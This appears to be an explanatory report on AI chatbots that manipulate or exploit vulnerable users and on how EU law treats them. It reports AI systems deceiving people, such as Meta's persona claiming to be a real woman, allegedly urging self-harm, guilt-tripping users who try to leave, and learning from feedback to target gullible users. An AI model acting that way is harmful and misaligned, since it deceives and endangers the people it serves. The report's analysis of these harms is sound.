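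The figure of one in 300 needs similar caution. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one in 300 ordinary conversations, its mistakes alone would produce that rate. The researchers report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure a "moderate" rating would be close enough when the human chose "severe". They also studied each conversation in isolation, using only one company's service, and they warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

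Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained on such ratings without correction could reward the wrong replies, as Williams and colleagues did deliberately in simulation. Users who had acted on Claude's suggestions and regretted it gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted a false belief gave higher ones, so the ratings are least useful when users have not noticed the harm.

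### Big sis Billie

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. According to Reuters, the persona flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Billie", fell on the way to the train and later died of his injuries.

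The conversation is the best-documented part of the case, because Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the messages. Meta declined to comment on his death but confirmed that an internal document on what its chatbots could say was authentic. The document had allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta said it removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. By confirming the document, Meta admitted what its rules had been, but it did not admit responsibility for his death. The account of the case comes from Reuters' reporting, not from a court's findings.

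The persona claimed to be real, and this seems to have influenced a man who was less able than most to recognise that the claim was false. Someone without his impairment might have asked for a video call or stopped replying. But the persona probably did not single him out. When a Reuters reporter tried Meta's personas months after his death, they were still flirting, claiming to be real people and suggesting meetings.

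The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. The notice, which the persona contradicted, was an especially weak safeguard for a man with cognitive impairment.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

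Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, with many of the complaint's specific allegations blacked out. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, later filed an unredacted version. A Reuters story carried by The Indian Express describes several of the conversations quoted in the unredacted complaint. The state says these conversations took place in 2025.

In one conversation, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to starve themselves for a week or two. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged someone who was considering cutting themselves. The filing also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, whose sender reported that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

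These are allegations, and the report mentions no admission by the company or ruling by a court. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said it prioritises users' safety. Google, which licensed the company's technology in 2024, denies any role in developing Character.AI's products.

In January 2026, both companies settled an earlier lawsuit brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who lived in Florida and died by suicide, allegedly with encouragement from one of the company's chatbots. The settlement is not a finding that the allegations were true.

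It is not clear how the conversations in Kentucky's filing came about. The state says at least some of the users were children, but the filing does not give everyone's age. Character.AI also hosts characters that its users create, so even a genuine transcript may not show who designed the character or whether they made it cruel on purpose. If the help-centre email is genuine, someone had warned the company, and the court could ask what the company did next.

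### Exploitation, neglect or pressure on everyone?

The cases involve different faults. Even without exploiting anyone, a company can fail to protect people from a danger it should have foreseen, or put the same pressure on everyone even though some are less able to resist it.

The replies to goodbyes are indiscriminate manipulation. They press people to stay for reasons that have little to do with whether staying is good for them, and the apps make money from engagement. De Freitas and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that the apps press lonely users harder, or that lonely users suffer most. Researchers could test the first possibility by repeating the audit with users who differ only in how lonely they seem.

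Most of the crisis failures in the 19 logs look more like negligence than exploitation. The users had stated the danger, and some of the chatbots' replies made it worse. The romantic replies are harder to classify. They could be exploitation if a company had rewarded its model for keeping attached users online, but the logs contain no information about how the models were trained.

In the simulation, some models gave worse replies because the user was delusional. But nobody gained from the missed interventions, and the models mostly followed the users' beliefs instead of using them to steer anyone. A developer who put one of these models into a companion app without testing for the problem would be negligent. The Anthropic study doesn't establish any of the three faults, because it can't separate Claude's contribution to the conversation from that of the vulnerable users.

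Meta's persona manipulated users indiscriminately, and Meta failed to protect the vulnerable ones. The persona apparently told many people that it was real, and Meta should have expected some of Messenger's enormous audience to be cognitively impaired. Calling this exploitation would require evidence that the persona's approach depended on signs of Wongbandue's impairment, but it behaved similarly with a reporter, which suggests that it didn't.

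Kentucky's allegations come closest to exploitation. If a chatbot used a person's shame about their weight to push them towards starving themselves, it used a vulnerability to move them towards harm, even if nobody profited. To show more than a failure to restrain a cruel character, the state would need evidence of how the company designed and trained the product. The state alleges that Character.AI put engagement ahead of children's welfare, but the quoted messages alone can't prove that.

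## What does the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities cover?

If the conversations in Kentucky's complaint had taken place in Europe, a regulator could have turned to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its Article 5 bans eight practices outright. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, protects people who are vulnerable for particular reasons, while Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, protects everybody from manipulative and deceptive techniques.

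The Act leaves most of the key terms undefined, so lawyers rely heavily on the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also wrote them before any authority could issue fines under Article 5, so its examples are predictions about how the law should apply rather than decided cases.

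### The four conditions

The exploitation ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour.
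4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Material distortion is a term from consumer law for influence strong enough to make people decide or act as they otherwise would not have.

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a web page from a German regulator, gives a different second condition for the exploitation ban, which is that the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. That condition belongs to the manipulation ban, and its appearance here seems to be a copying error. The difference matters because a system can exploit a child's craving for rewards openly.

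### Who has to comply

The first condition covers almost any commercial chatbot. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one under its own authority. If the widower's shop sells in the EU and licenses its assistant from a developer, the developer would normally be the provider and the shop the deployer. The European Commission expects each to prevent what it is best placed to prevent. The developer should build in safeguards against foreseeable exploitation, and the shop must not bypass them. The shop remains liable for how it uses the assistant, even if that use breaches the developer's terms. A company outside the EU must also comply if it offers its system there.

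Article 5 doesn't contain the words "provider" and "deployer". PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that this leaves some doubt about whether the bans also bind others.

The Act does not apply to research and testing before a product's release, so Williams and colleagues could have run their experiments in Europe even though the experiments produced chatbots that targeted susceptible users. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A hobbyist who writes a cruel character for a chat app might therefore escape the ban, but the company that runs the app would not. A developer cannot avoid the ban by releasing a system free under an open-source licence.

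### Age, disability and social or economic situation

The European Commission understands vulnerability broadly, as any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that can affect a person's decisions or behaviour, but the susceptibility has to result from one of the three listed grounds. Exploitation means objectively making use of it in a way that harms the person or somebody else. If a shop uses a man's grief to sell him a plan he enjoys, and nobody is harmed, this legal definition is not met, even though the shop exploits him in the ethical sense.

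The ban's age category covers everyone under 18, as well as older people, whether or not they have dementia. One of the Commission's examples for children is an AI toy that keeps them playing by offering digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses how each child plays and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. For older people, the examples include personalised scams that exploit reduced cognitive capacity, and targeted sales of expensive medical treatments or unnecessary insurance.

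Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, keeps someone from taking part in society on equal terms. The example closest to the shop's assistant is a therapeutic chatbot that uses the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. An app that disabled people can't use doesn't exploit them, because it makes no use of their disability.

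The Act's introductory recitals give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a "specific social or economic situation". The Commission adds migrants and refugees. It reads the term as mostly covering lasting characteristics, but accepts that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may also count. In its main example, an algorithm advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble.

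A company can use postcodes to target poor people without recording that anyone is poor. The Commission treats a proxy that closely tracks a protected characteristic much like the characteristic itself, but does not extend this to looser clues such as a person's brand of phone, how often they travel or the size of their city. A chatbot that combined fifty such clues might estimate someone's debts quite well, and the Commission's guidelines do not make clear how the ban would apply to it.

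None of these conditions requires the system to infer anything explicitly. The law could apply to an assistant that has learned to respond to signs of old age, if it exploits a vulnerability that comes with old age. But Williams and colleagues' models targeted people whose notes implied they were gullible, and gullibility is not on the list. A gullible 40-year-old with a good job and no disability would have to rely on the manipulation ban.

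### How much distortion and how much harm?

A system distorts behaviour materially only if its influence is substantial. According to the European Commission, an authority can act before anyone has given in if it shows that the system is likely to have this effect, given the circumstances and the available science. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system affects, but they may consider a particular person instead if the influence is highly personalised. That exception could be important for chatbots, because each conversation may be different.

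Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission would consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm that would be minor for most adults may be significant for a child.

By this standard, the widower's 480 dollars a year probably isn't significant harm, at least if he can afford it and can cancel. If the shop sold the plan the same way to 100,000 forgetful customers, it would take 48 million dollars a year from them. The Commission regards the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. A company that takes a little from many people might therefore stay within the law.

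For the ban to apply, there must also be a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* suggests treating this link as a fifth condition. An experiment like De Freitas and colleagues' can show that a manipulative goodbye keeps people chatting, but other evidence is needed to show that the extra chatting harms them.

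An authority must also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The Commission does not hold a company responsible for harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as depression caused by events in the user's life that the company doesn't know about.

### Why the company need not intend it

The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour. The European Parliament had the wording extended to systems that merely have that effect.

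The extension matters for systems that learn from feedback. The European Commission notes, in discussing the manipulation ban, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback if those techniques earn high scores, without anyone intending this. The Commission interprets "objective" and "effect" the same way for both bans. The sales-trained assistant could therefore break the law even if no one at the shop had thought of having it mention a customer's dead wife.

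But the Commission doesn't count manipulative behaviour as a purposefully manipulative technique if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data also doesn't automatically exploit them, because it doesn't target them. That changes if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them serious harm, but doesn't correct it.

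A company that avoids testing its product may still breach the ban, because the Commission considers what the company could reasonably have foreseen, not just what it knew. After Williams and colleagues' experiments, a company that trains a chatbot on user approval would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

### Why loneliness is not on the list

In its guidelines, the European Commission excludes grievances and loneliness from the exploitation ban, which is the most important limit for chatbots. The Commission's reason is that these "may be experienced by any person" and are therefore not specific in a socio-economic sense. It adds that the manipulation ban may still cover their exploitation.

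"Grievances" normally means complaints, but it may be a slip for "grief" here, since it appears next to "loneliness". Either way, bereavement probably falls outside the exploitation ban, because anybody can lose a husband or wife.

The Commission's reasoning is not entirely convincing, because almost anyone can lose a job or fall into debt, and the Commission accepts that unemployment and over-indebtedness may count. A better reason for the distinction is that an outsider can establish unemployment and debt from records, whereas loneliness is a feeling. An authority could check whether a man was over-indebted when a chatbot sold him a loan, but it would have more trouble checking whether he was lonely, since even researchers disagree about where to set the cutoff for loneliness.

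However, the Act refers to a "social or economic situation", which the Commission shortens to "socio-economic". Living alone after fifty years of marriage is surely a specific social situation in the ordinary sense. A court could accept that argument, because the Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, or reject it because the recital's examples are poverty and minority status, which place people in disadvantaged groups.

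Loneliness can still matter, but only if the person also qualifies on another ground, such as age. The Commission observes that many older people are isolated and that a system may exploit this to manipulate them more effectively. For a lonely 78-year-old whose judgement has declined with age, an authority could treat his isolation as making the exploitation worse.

### What the manipulation ban adds

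The manipulation ban protects lonely and bereaved people along with everyone else, but it is harder to satisfy.

| | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Anyone | People vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits the vulnerability |
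| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion that appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
| Harm | Significant, or reasonably likely to be | The same |

The extra requirement is appreciable impairment, which the European Commission takes to mean that the technique substantially reduces a person's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. The exploitation ban omits this requirement because the Commission assumes that children and the other protected groups are already less able to make such decisions. The Commission doesn't assume this about a lonely adult, so an authority would have to show that the chatbot impaired her judgement.

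The ban covers open manipulation as well as hidden manipulation. The Commission considers most manipulation covert, as Susser and colleagues do, but a recital extends the ban to influence that people notice and still can't resist. This includes the open cases that Klenk used against the view that manipulation is hidden influence, such as tempting a recovering alcoholic with drink. So a notice explaining how the shop's assistant adapts to customers' moods would not automatically protect the shop.

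The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion by considering whether the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and serves both sides' interests. This roughly combines the disclosure test and the benefit test. The Commission also allows for benevolent manipulation. In one example, the manipulation ban does not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit is large.

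The guidelines give two examples of companion apps. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to serious harm such as suicide. The Commission presents this as the kind of psychological harm that the ban addresses. The second is also human-like, which makes users more engaged, but it doesn't manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The second app is lawful, though the two might be very hard to tell apart in their first month.

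When both bans might apply, the Commission would choose according to the main feature of the practice. If a system targets a protected group, the exploitation ban applies. If it would manipulate anybody, the manipulation ban takes precedence, though the authority should still consider the effects on vulnerable users. Oddly, this means the manipulation ban's extra requirement applies to a company that sends the same manipulative goodbye to children and adults, but not to one that sends it only to children.

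### Six cases

Suppose a ten-year-old tells the chatbot in a children's homework app that she has no friends. It replies that it is her best friend and would be sad if she left, and she starts staying up late to talk to it. This is a strong case under the exploitation ban. The European Commission gives a very similar example of a system that encourages unhealthy attachment in children by imitating human emotions. The ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, and children form attachments to such systems more readily than adults, so it doesn't matter that loneliness is not a listed ground. An authority would still need evidence of likely harm, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other children.

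A woman of 71 with dementia keeps buying the same food supplement because she forgets she has already ordered it. The shop's AI assistant, trained on sales, offers her a larger pack each time. She belongs to a protected group through both age and disability, and someone who developed dementia at 52 would qualify through disability alone. The assistant doesn't need to have diagnosed her, but it does need to make use of her forgetfulness, and an assistant that offers every customer a larger pack may not be doing so. The case is much stronger if tests show that it makes more offers to customers who repeat themselves. The harm depends on how much of her money she has lost.

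Thongbue Wongbandue, the man who died after setting out to meet "Big sis Billie", lived in New Jersey, where the Act doesn't apply. In Europe, his impairment since a stroke would probably have counted as a disability. But Meta's persona apparently told many people that it was real, so an authority would be more likely to treat this as a deceptive technique under the manipulation ban. The notice that AI had generated the messages might not have been a sufficient defence, because the Commission accepts that deception can sometimes distort people's behaviour despite such a notice.

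The assistant's remarks about the widower's wife and his quiet evenings use his grief, which the exploitation ban probably doesn't cover. Treating his repeated question as hesitation uses his forgetfulness, which the ban does cover if age is the cause. Neither the exploitation ban nor the manipulation ban is likely to apply to a plan that costs 480 dollars a year. If the assistant had used the same remarks to sell him an investment that used up his savings, the harm would be significant, and an authority would have to work out which remarks had persuaded him. A bereaved woman of 40 could rely only on the manipulation ban.

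Over-indebtedness is a simpler case. Suppose a man in debt asks a chatbot about payday loans for the third time in a month, and it steers him towards the most expensive one because the lender pays a referral fee. A loan he can't repay could easily cause him significant financial harm. His debt can count as a vulnerability even if he may clear it in two years, since the Commission allows for temporary situations of this kind. It is less clear whether the ban protects someone who is only short of money for a few days, because the Commission wants a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, not just an individual circumstance. A bank may still consider a customer's debts in order to protect him, as long as it complies with financial, consumer and other relevant law.

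A final example is a lonely 35-year-old whose companion chatbot tells her it needs her whenever she tries to leave. She is an adult with a job and no disability, so the exploitation ban does not protect her. Under the manipulation ban, an authority would need to show that these replies impaired her judgement and were likely to harm her seriously. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments covered only the minutes after a user said goodbye, so the authority would also need evidence of what happened over months, such as lost friendships, heavy spending or suicidal thoughts.

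### Emotions inferred from text

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes chatbots that recognise a user's emotional state during a conversation and mimic it, which creates a kind of bond. The Act also has rules about inferring emotions, but they mostly don't cover a chatbot that does this from written words, even if it detects grief.

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and sets transparency requirements for it. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as the face, the voice or the way someone walks. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as having the same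 limit, to keep the rules consistent.

The emotion recognition rules would apply if the assistant detected sadness in the widower's voice, but not if he typed the same words and it detected sadness in their meaning. They would also apply if it judged his mood from the rhythm of his typing, because the Commission counts keystrokes as biometric. An employer could apparently use a chatbot to identify unhappy staff from their messages without breaking the emotion ban, although data protection or employment law might still prevent it.

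The boundary makes some sense given the reasons for the rules. A recital sets out serious doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because people show feelings differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply less when a man writes that his wife has died. But when the concern is exploitation, a correct inference can be more dangerous than a wrong one, and a person's words may reveal more than their facial expression.

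The other bans can still apply to what a company does with the inference. The Commission's examples of manipulation include an advertising system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the harm were significant, the ban on manipulation would presumably apply whether the system used a camera or a chat window.

### Fines and complaints

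The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were already on the market. The rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for EU countries to choose the authorities that enforce the Act. Between those dates, people could ask a national court to stop a banned practice, but no authority could fine anyone for it.

Breaking the ban carries the highest fines in the Act, up to 35 million euros or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The 7% is higher when turnover exceeds 500 million euros.

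Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules may complain to a national authority, even if the practice did not affect them. The authority can also investigate on its own initiative. The widower sees only his own conversation, so both options are useful here. His daughter might complain after reading his messages, and an authority could then test the assistant on matched customers. If a case affects other countries, the authority must inform the European Commission and its counterparts there.

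### Is the threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that both bans have a high threshold and that parts of it are very subjective. It singles out the idea that a subliminal technique might influence how a person forms values and opinions, which an authority could find difficult to apply.

Krook is mainly concerned with harm that builds up slowly. He accepts that the Act covers such harm, but he doubts that it will prevent it in long relationships with therapeutic chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood for months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He also thinks telling users they are talking to an AI does little good, because they can become attached to it anyway. He cites evidence that such labels may even increase their trust.

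The Commission's guidelines recognise that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed, and they do not require it to appear by any particular time. It would still be difficult to prove that a therapeutic chatbot contributed to the harm. People often turn to one because something is already making them unhappy, so the company can nearly always point to another cause. An authority would probably need records of many users over a long period, and a comparison group, to show how much the chatbot contributed.

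*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a draft of the exploitation ban that covered vulnerabilities due to "known or predicted personality traits" as well as age and incapacity. The paper criticises the draft for never defining personality traits, and says legislators would probably have to borrow a model from psychology, such as one that scores people on openness and four other dimensions. The final ban omits the phrase, which avoids the problem of definition but also removes the words that most directly described inferred vulnerability. A system that predicts from someone's messages that he is impulsive, and uses this to sell him things, would have fitted the draft much better than the final text.

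The European Commission argues for reading these bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the largest fines. It also wants to leave room for ordinary advertising and for systems that help vulnerable people, such as assistants for older people and learning tools for children. This concern is reasonable, since the careful assistant changed its replies because the widower was grieving, and a shop that feared a fine of 7% of its turnover for a badly judged condolence might tell its assistant to ignore grief altogether.

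That argument supports requiring significant harm better than it supports leaving out loneliness. The harm requirement already keeps tactless condolences and slightly pushy sales pitches outside the exploitation ban. If loneliness counted as a vulnerability, the ban would still apply only where a system had distorted a lonely person's behaviour and significantly harmed them, or was likely to. Excluding loneliness therefore matters only in serious cases, where an authority must now also prove that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique and appreciably impaired the person's judgement.

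The Commission's other defence is that a practice that escapes both bans may still be illegal under other EU law. Consumer law, for example, has no threshold of significant harm, so the widower's 480 dollars might be enough.

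## How does consumer law treat sellers who exploit weakness?

Under European consumer law, a sales practice can be illegal simply because it leads people to buy something they would not otherwise have bought.

The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A directive is an EU law that each member state writes into its own national law. This one covers whatever businesses do to sell to consumers before, during and after a sale, and it binds businesses outside the EU that target consumers inside it. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, describes it as a general safety net. The Directive therefore applies to chatbots, although it was not written with them in mind.

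### The average consumer and the vulnerable group

The Directive has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, or telling a consumer that the seller's job or livelihood is in danger unless he buys. A companion chatbot that claims to need its user makes a similar appeal, though not about a job or livelihood.

For practices that aren't on the list, an authority can use a two-part general test. It must show that the seller fell short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of an honest trader. It must also show that the practice caused material distortion or was likely to. The Directive defines this as appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

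The default standard is the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A judge may decide how this imaginary person would react without commissioning a survey. If a seller directs a practice at a particular group, such as teenagers, the standard becomes the average member of that group.

Article 5(3) protects some groups even when the seller addressed everybody. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable to it because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". It must also be reasonable to expect the seller to have foreseen this effect. The authority then judges the practice by its likely effect on the average member of the group.

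Suppose a publisher emails a million people a magazine offer that resembles a renewal notice. The average consumer sees that she doesn't subscribe to the magazine and deletes the email, but the average person with dementia may assume that she already subscribes, and pay. If the publisher could have foreseen this, an authority can judge the email by its effect on people with dementia, whether or not the publisher meant to mislead them.

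Consumer law's use of the word "credulity" extends protection to people who are merely gullible, whom the AI Act's exploitation ban doesn't cover. Gullible people rarely form a clearly identifiable group in ordinary life, but they did in the experiments where chatbots learned to target users whose memory notes implied that they were gullible. A company that stored such notes would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known who belonged to the group.

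Whether the widower is protected depends largely on how an authority defines the group. The average 78-year-old is neither forgetful nor recently bereaved, so a test based on age alone may not help him, but one based on people with failing memories would. Grief is not on the Directive's list of vulnerabilities. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission interprets the list broadly and accepts that vulnerability can depend on context, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

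### Exploiting a misfortune

Grief fits more easily into the Directive's rules on aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and this leads or is likely to lead him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer, even without threatening force.

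Article 9 lists factors for an authority to consider, including whether the seller exploited a specific misfortune or circumstance that the seller knew about and that was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The death of a wife last month is surely such a misfortune, but the authority must still find that the seller applied pressure.

Orange Polska, a Polish telephone company, had couriers wait while customers signed contracts. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that this practice is not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned that customers who delayed would get worse terms. The widower's assistant applied similarly mild pressure when it told him that he had practically decided. The shop could argue that it has no power over a man who can close a browser window, but that argument is weaker if he has come to depend on the assistant for company.

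The awareness requirement is hard to apply when the seller uses software, a situation the drafters did not have to consider. The widower mentioned his wife's death to a program, and perhaps nobody at the shop has read the message. A court could reasonably treat a shop as aware of what its systems record, since otherwise it could escape the rule by replacing its sales staff with software. Awareness would be harder to establish if the assistant had only learned to produce certain sentences in response to certain cues. The authority might then have a stronger case under the general test, which requires only that the seller could have foreseen the problem.

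In the 2021 guidance, the Commission applies these rules to data-driven selling. In one example, a trader works out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements to match. In another, a trader knows that someone has had trouble repaying credit and uses this to target them with offers of more credit. The Commission thinks such practices could amount to undue influence, but most authorities have little experience of proving them.

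### What Compass Banca decided

A seller might argue that the average consumer is always careful and well informed, and so would not fall for a psychological trick. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this argument in its November 2024 judgment in *Compass Banca*.

Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, considered this an aggressive practice. It thought customers who saw the two products presented together would believe they could not have the loan without the insurance, an influence psychologists call framing. The authority fined the lender and thought it should have left seven days between the signing of the loan and insurance contracts.

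An Italian court asked whether the average consumer is perfectly rational or has the limits on reasoning that psychologists describe. The Court of Justice kept the traditional definition but held that it does not rule out that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair people's decisions. It also held that selling a loan and unrelated insurance together is not aggressive in all circumstances, so an authority must examine the facts of each case. If the authority finds the practice unfair, it may require a gap between signing the loan contract and signing the insurance contract, if no less restrictive measure would work as well.

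Under the judgment, an authority can use psychological evidence without first showing that the customers belonged to a vulnerable group. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on goodbyes is an example, because they didn't select their participants for loneliness. The authority would still have to show that a particular practice was likely to distort people's decisions, and naming a bias wouldn't be enough.

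The remedy also suits the widower. The careful assistant told him he could wait until next week to decide, which gave him roughly what the Italian authority wanted for borrowers.

### Could anybody be made vulnerable?

Natali Helberger and colleagues think consumer law needs a larger change. They argue for it in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a study for the European consumer organisation BEUC, and in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022).

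Unlike a supermarket, an online shop can show each customer something different, record how they respond and adjust what they see next. By experimenting this way, it can learn when and how almost any customer becomes easier to influence, not just those who are already weak. Customers cannot see the experiment or compare their screens with anyone else's. Helberger and colleagues call this *digital vulnerability*. They regard it as universal because it comes from the relationship between the company and its customers and from the design of the marketplace.

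In the philosophers' terms, everyone who shops online is dispositionally vulnerable, and the company can make that vulnerability occurrent. Helberger and colleagues conclude that the law should stop treating vulnerable consumers as exceptions. They would also shift some of the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their data-driven practices are fair.

The DSA Observatory (2026), a research group that follows EU platform law, recommended a clause that would make exploiting digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence. Writing for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that money trouble, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour and adapt to them.

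If every consumer is vulnerable, a separate test for vulnerable consumers changes nothing, because the average member of that group is the average consumer. Helberger and colleagues' argument is therefore a better case for changing the general test and the burden of proof than for widening the category of vulnerable consumers. Consumers with conditions such as dementia still need a separate test.

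Experiments on flattery and on goodbyes show that chatbots can influence ordinary adults, at least briefly. The evidence that companies can tell when a particular person is vulnerable is weaker, since models that guess age or income from chats make many mistakes. But the argument doesn't depend on accurate guesses, because a company that counts only sales can profit even when most of its guesses are wrong.

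### The Digital Fairness Act's new test

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have yet to take positions and may change any part of it. Despite its name, the Act would cover selling offline as well as online. SCL, a British association for technology law, explains that it would keep the general test, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the blacklist. Where the Act conflicts with a more specific EU law, such as the AI Act, that law would prevail.

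The proposal changes the test for vulnerable groups by replacing infirmity with disability, keeping age and credulity, and adding any misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The added words come from the old aggressive-practices factor on exploiting a misfortune, but moving them changes what an authority has to prove. The old factor applied only if the seller was aware of the misfortune, whereas the group test applies if the seller could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability, as Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Any shop with thousands of customers can foresee that some are recently bereaved, so it could no longer rely on the fact that nobody had read the widower's messages.

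Legal 500's summary also describes the test as covering practices that "primarily" affect vulnerable people, whereas the Directive uses the word "only". If the proposal does make that change, the test could cover the speech about quiet evenings even if it also sways a few customers who are not bereaved.

Lawyers and academics disagree about how much the new wording adds. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) treat it mostly as a clarification of how people already interpret the Directive, and welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. The British technology trade association techUK complains in *The Digital Fairness Act* that the phrase is vague and that the Commission has not clarified what it covers. Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough",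 Domínguez de Olazábal instead fears that the test is too strict.

Her worry has some basis. The 2021 guidance lets vulnerability depend on context, without a fixed threshold. The new wording requires a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, which leaves out someone who is only tired or a little short of money. Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" might also exclude a short illness, unless it was grave enough to count as a misfortune. The widower would clearly benefit from the change, and the lonely 35-year-old with the companion chatbot might too, if an authority could show that her loneliness impaired her judgement. That is still better than her position under the AI Act's exploitation ban, from which the Commission excludes even severe loneliness.

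### Deceptive design

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Digital Services Act of 2022 already prohibits dark patterns on online platforms, except for practices already covered by the 2005 Directive or data protection law. Article 10 of the proposed act would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort consumers' behaviour. A breach would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

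The shop would probably have a weak case if it argued that its assistant's sentences are content and not part of an interface. Legal 500 reports that the ban covers interfaces people hear as well as those they see, and a shop that trains an assistant to maximise sales is designing how customers deal with it. But a court would have to decide whether the assistant's sentences count as part of an interface.

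The Commission also wants to add ten dark patterns to the blacklist, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) adds confirm-shaming, or making people feel bad about saying no, as in "We're sad to see you go".

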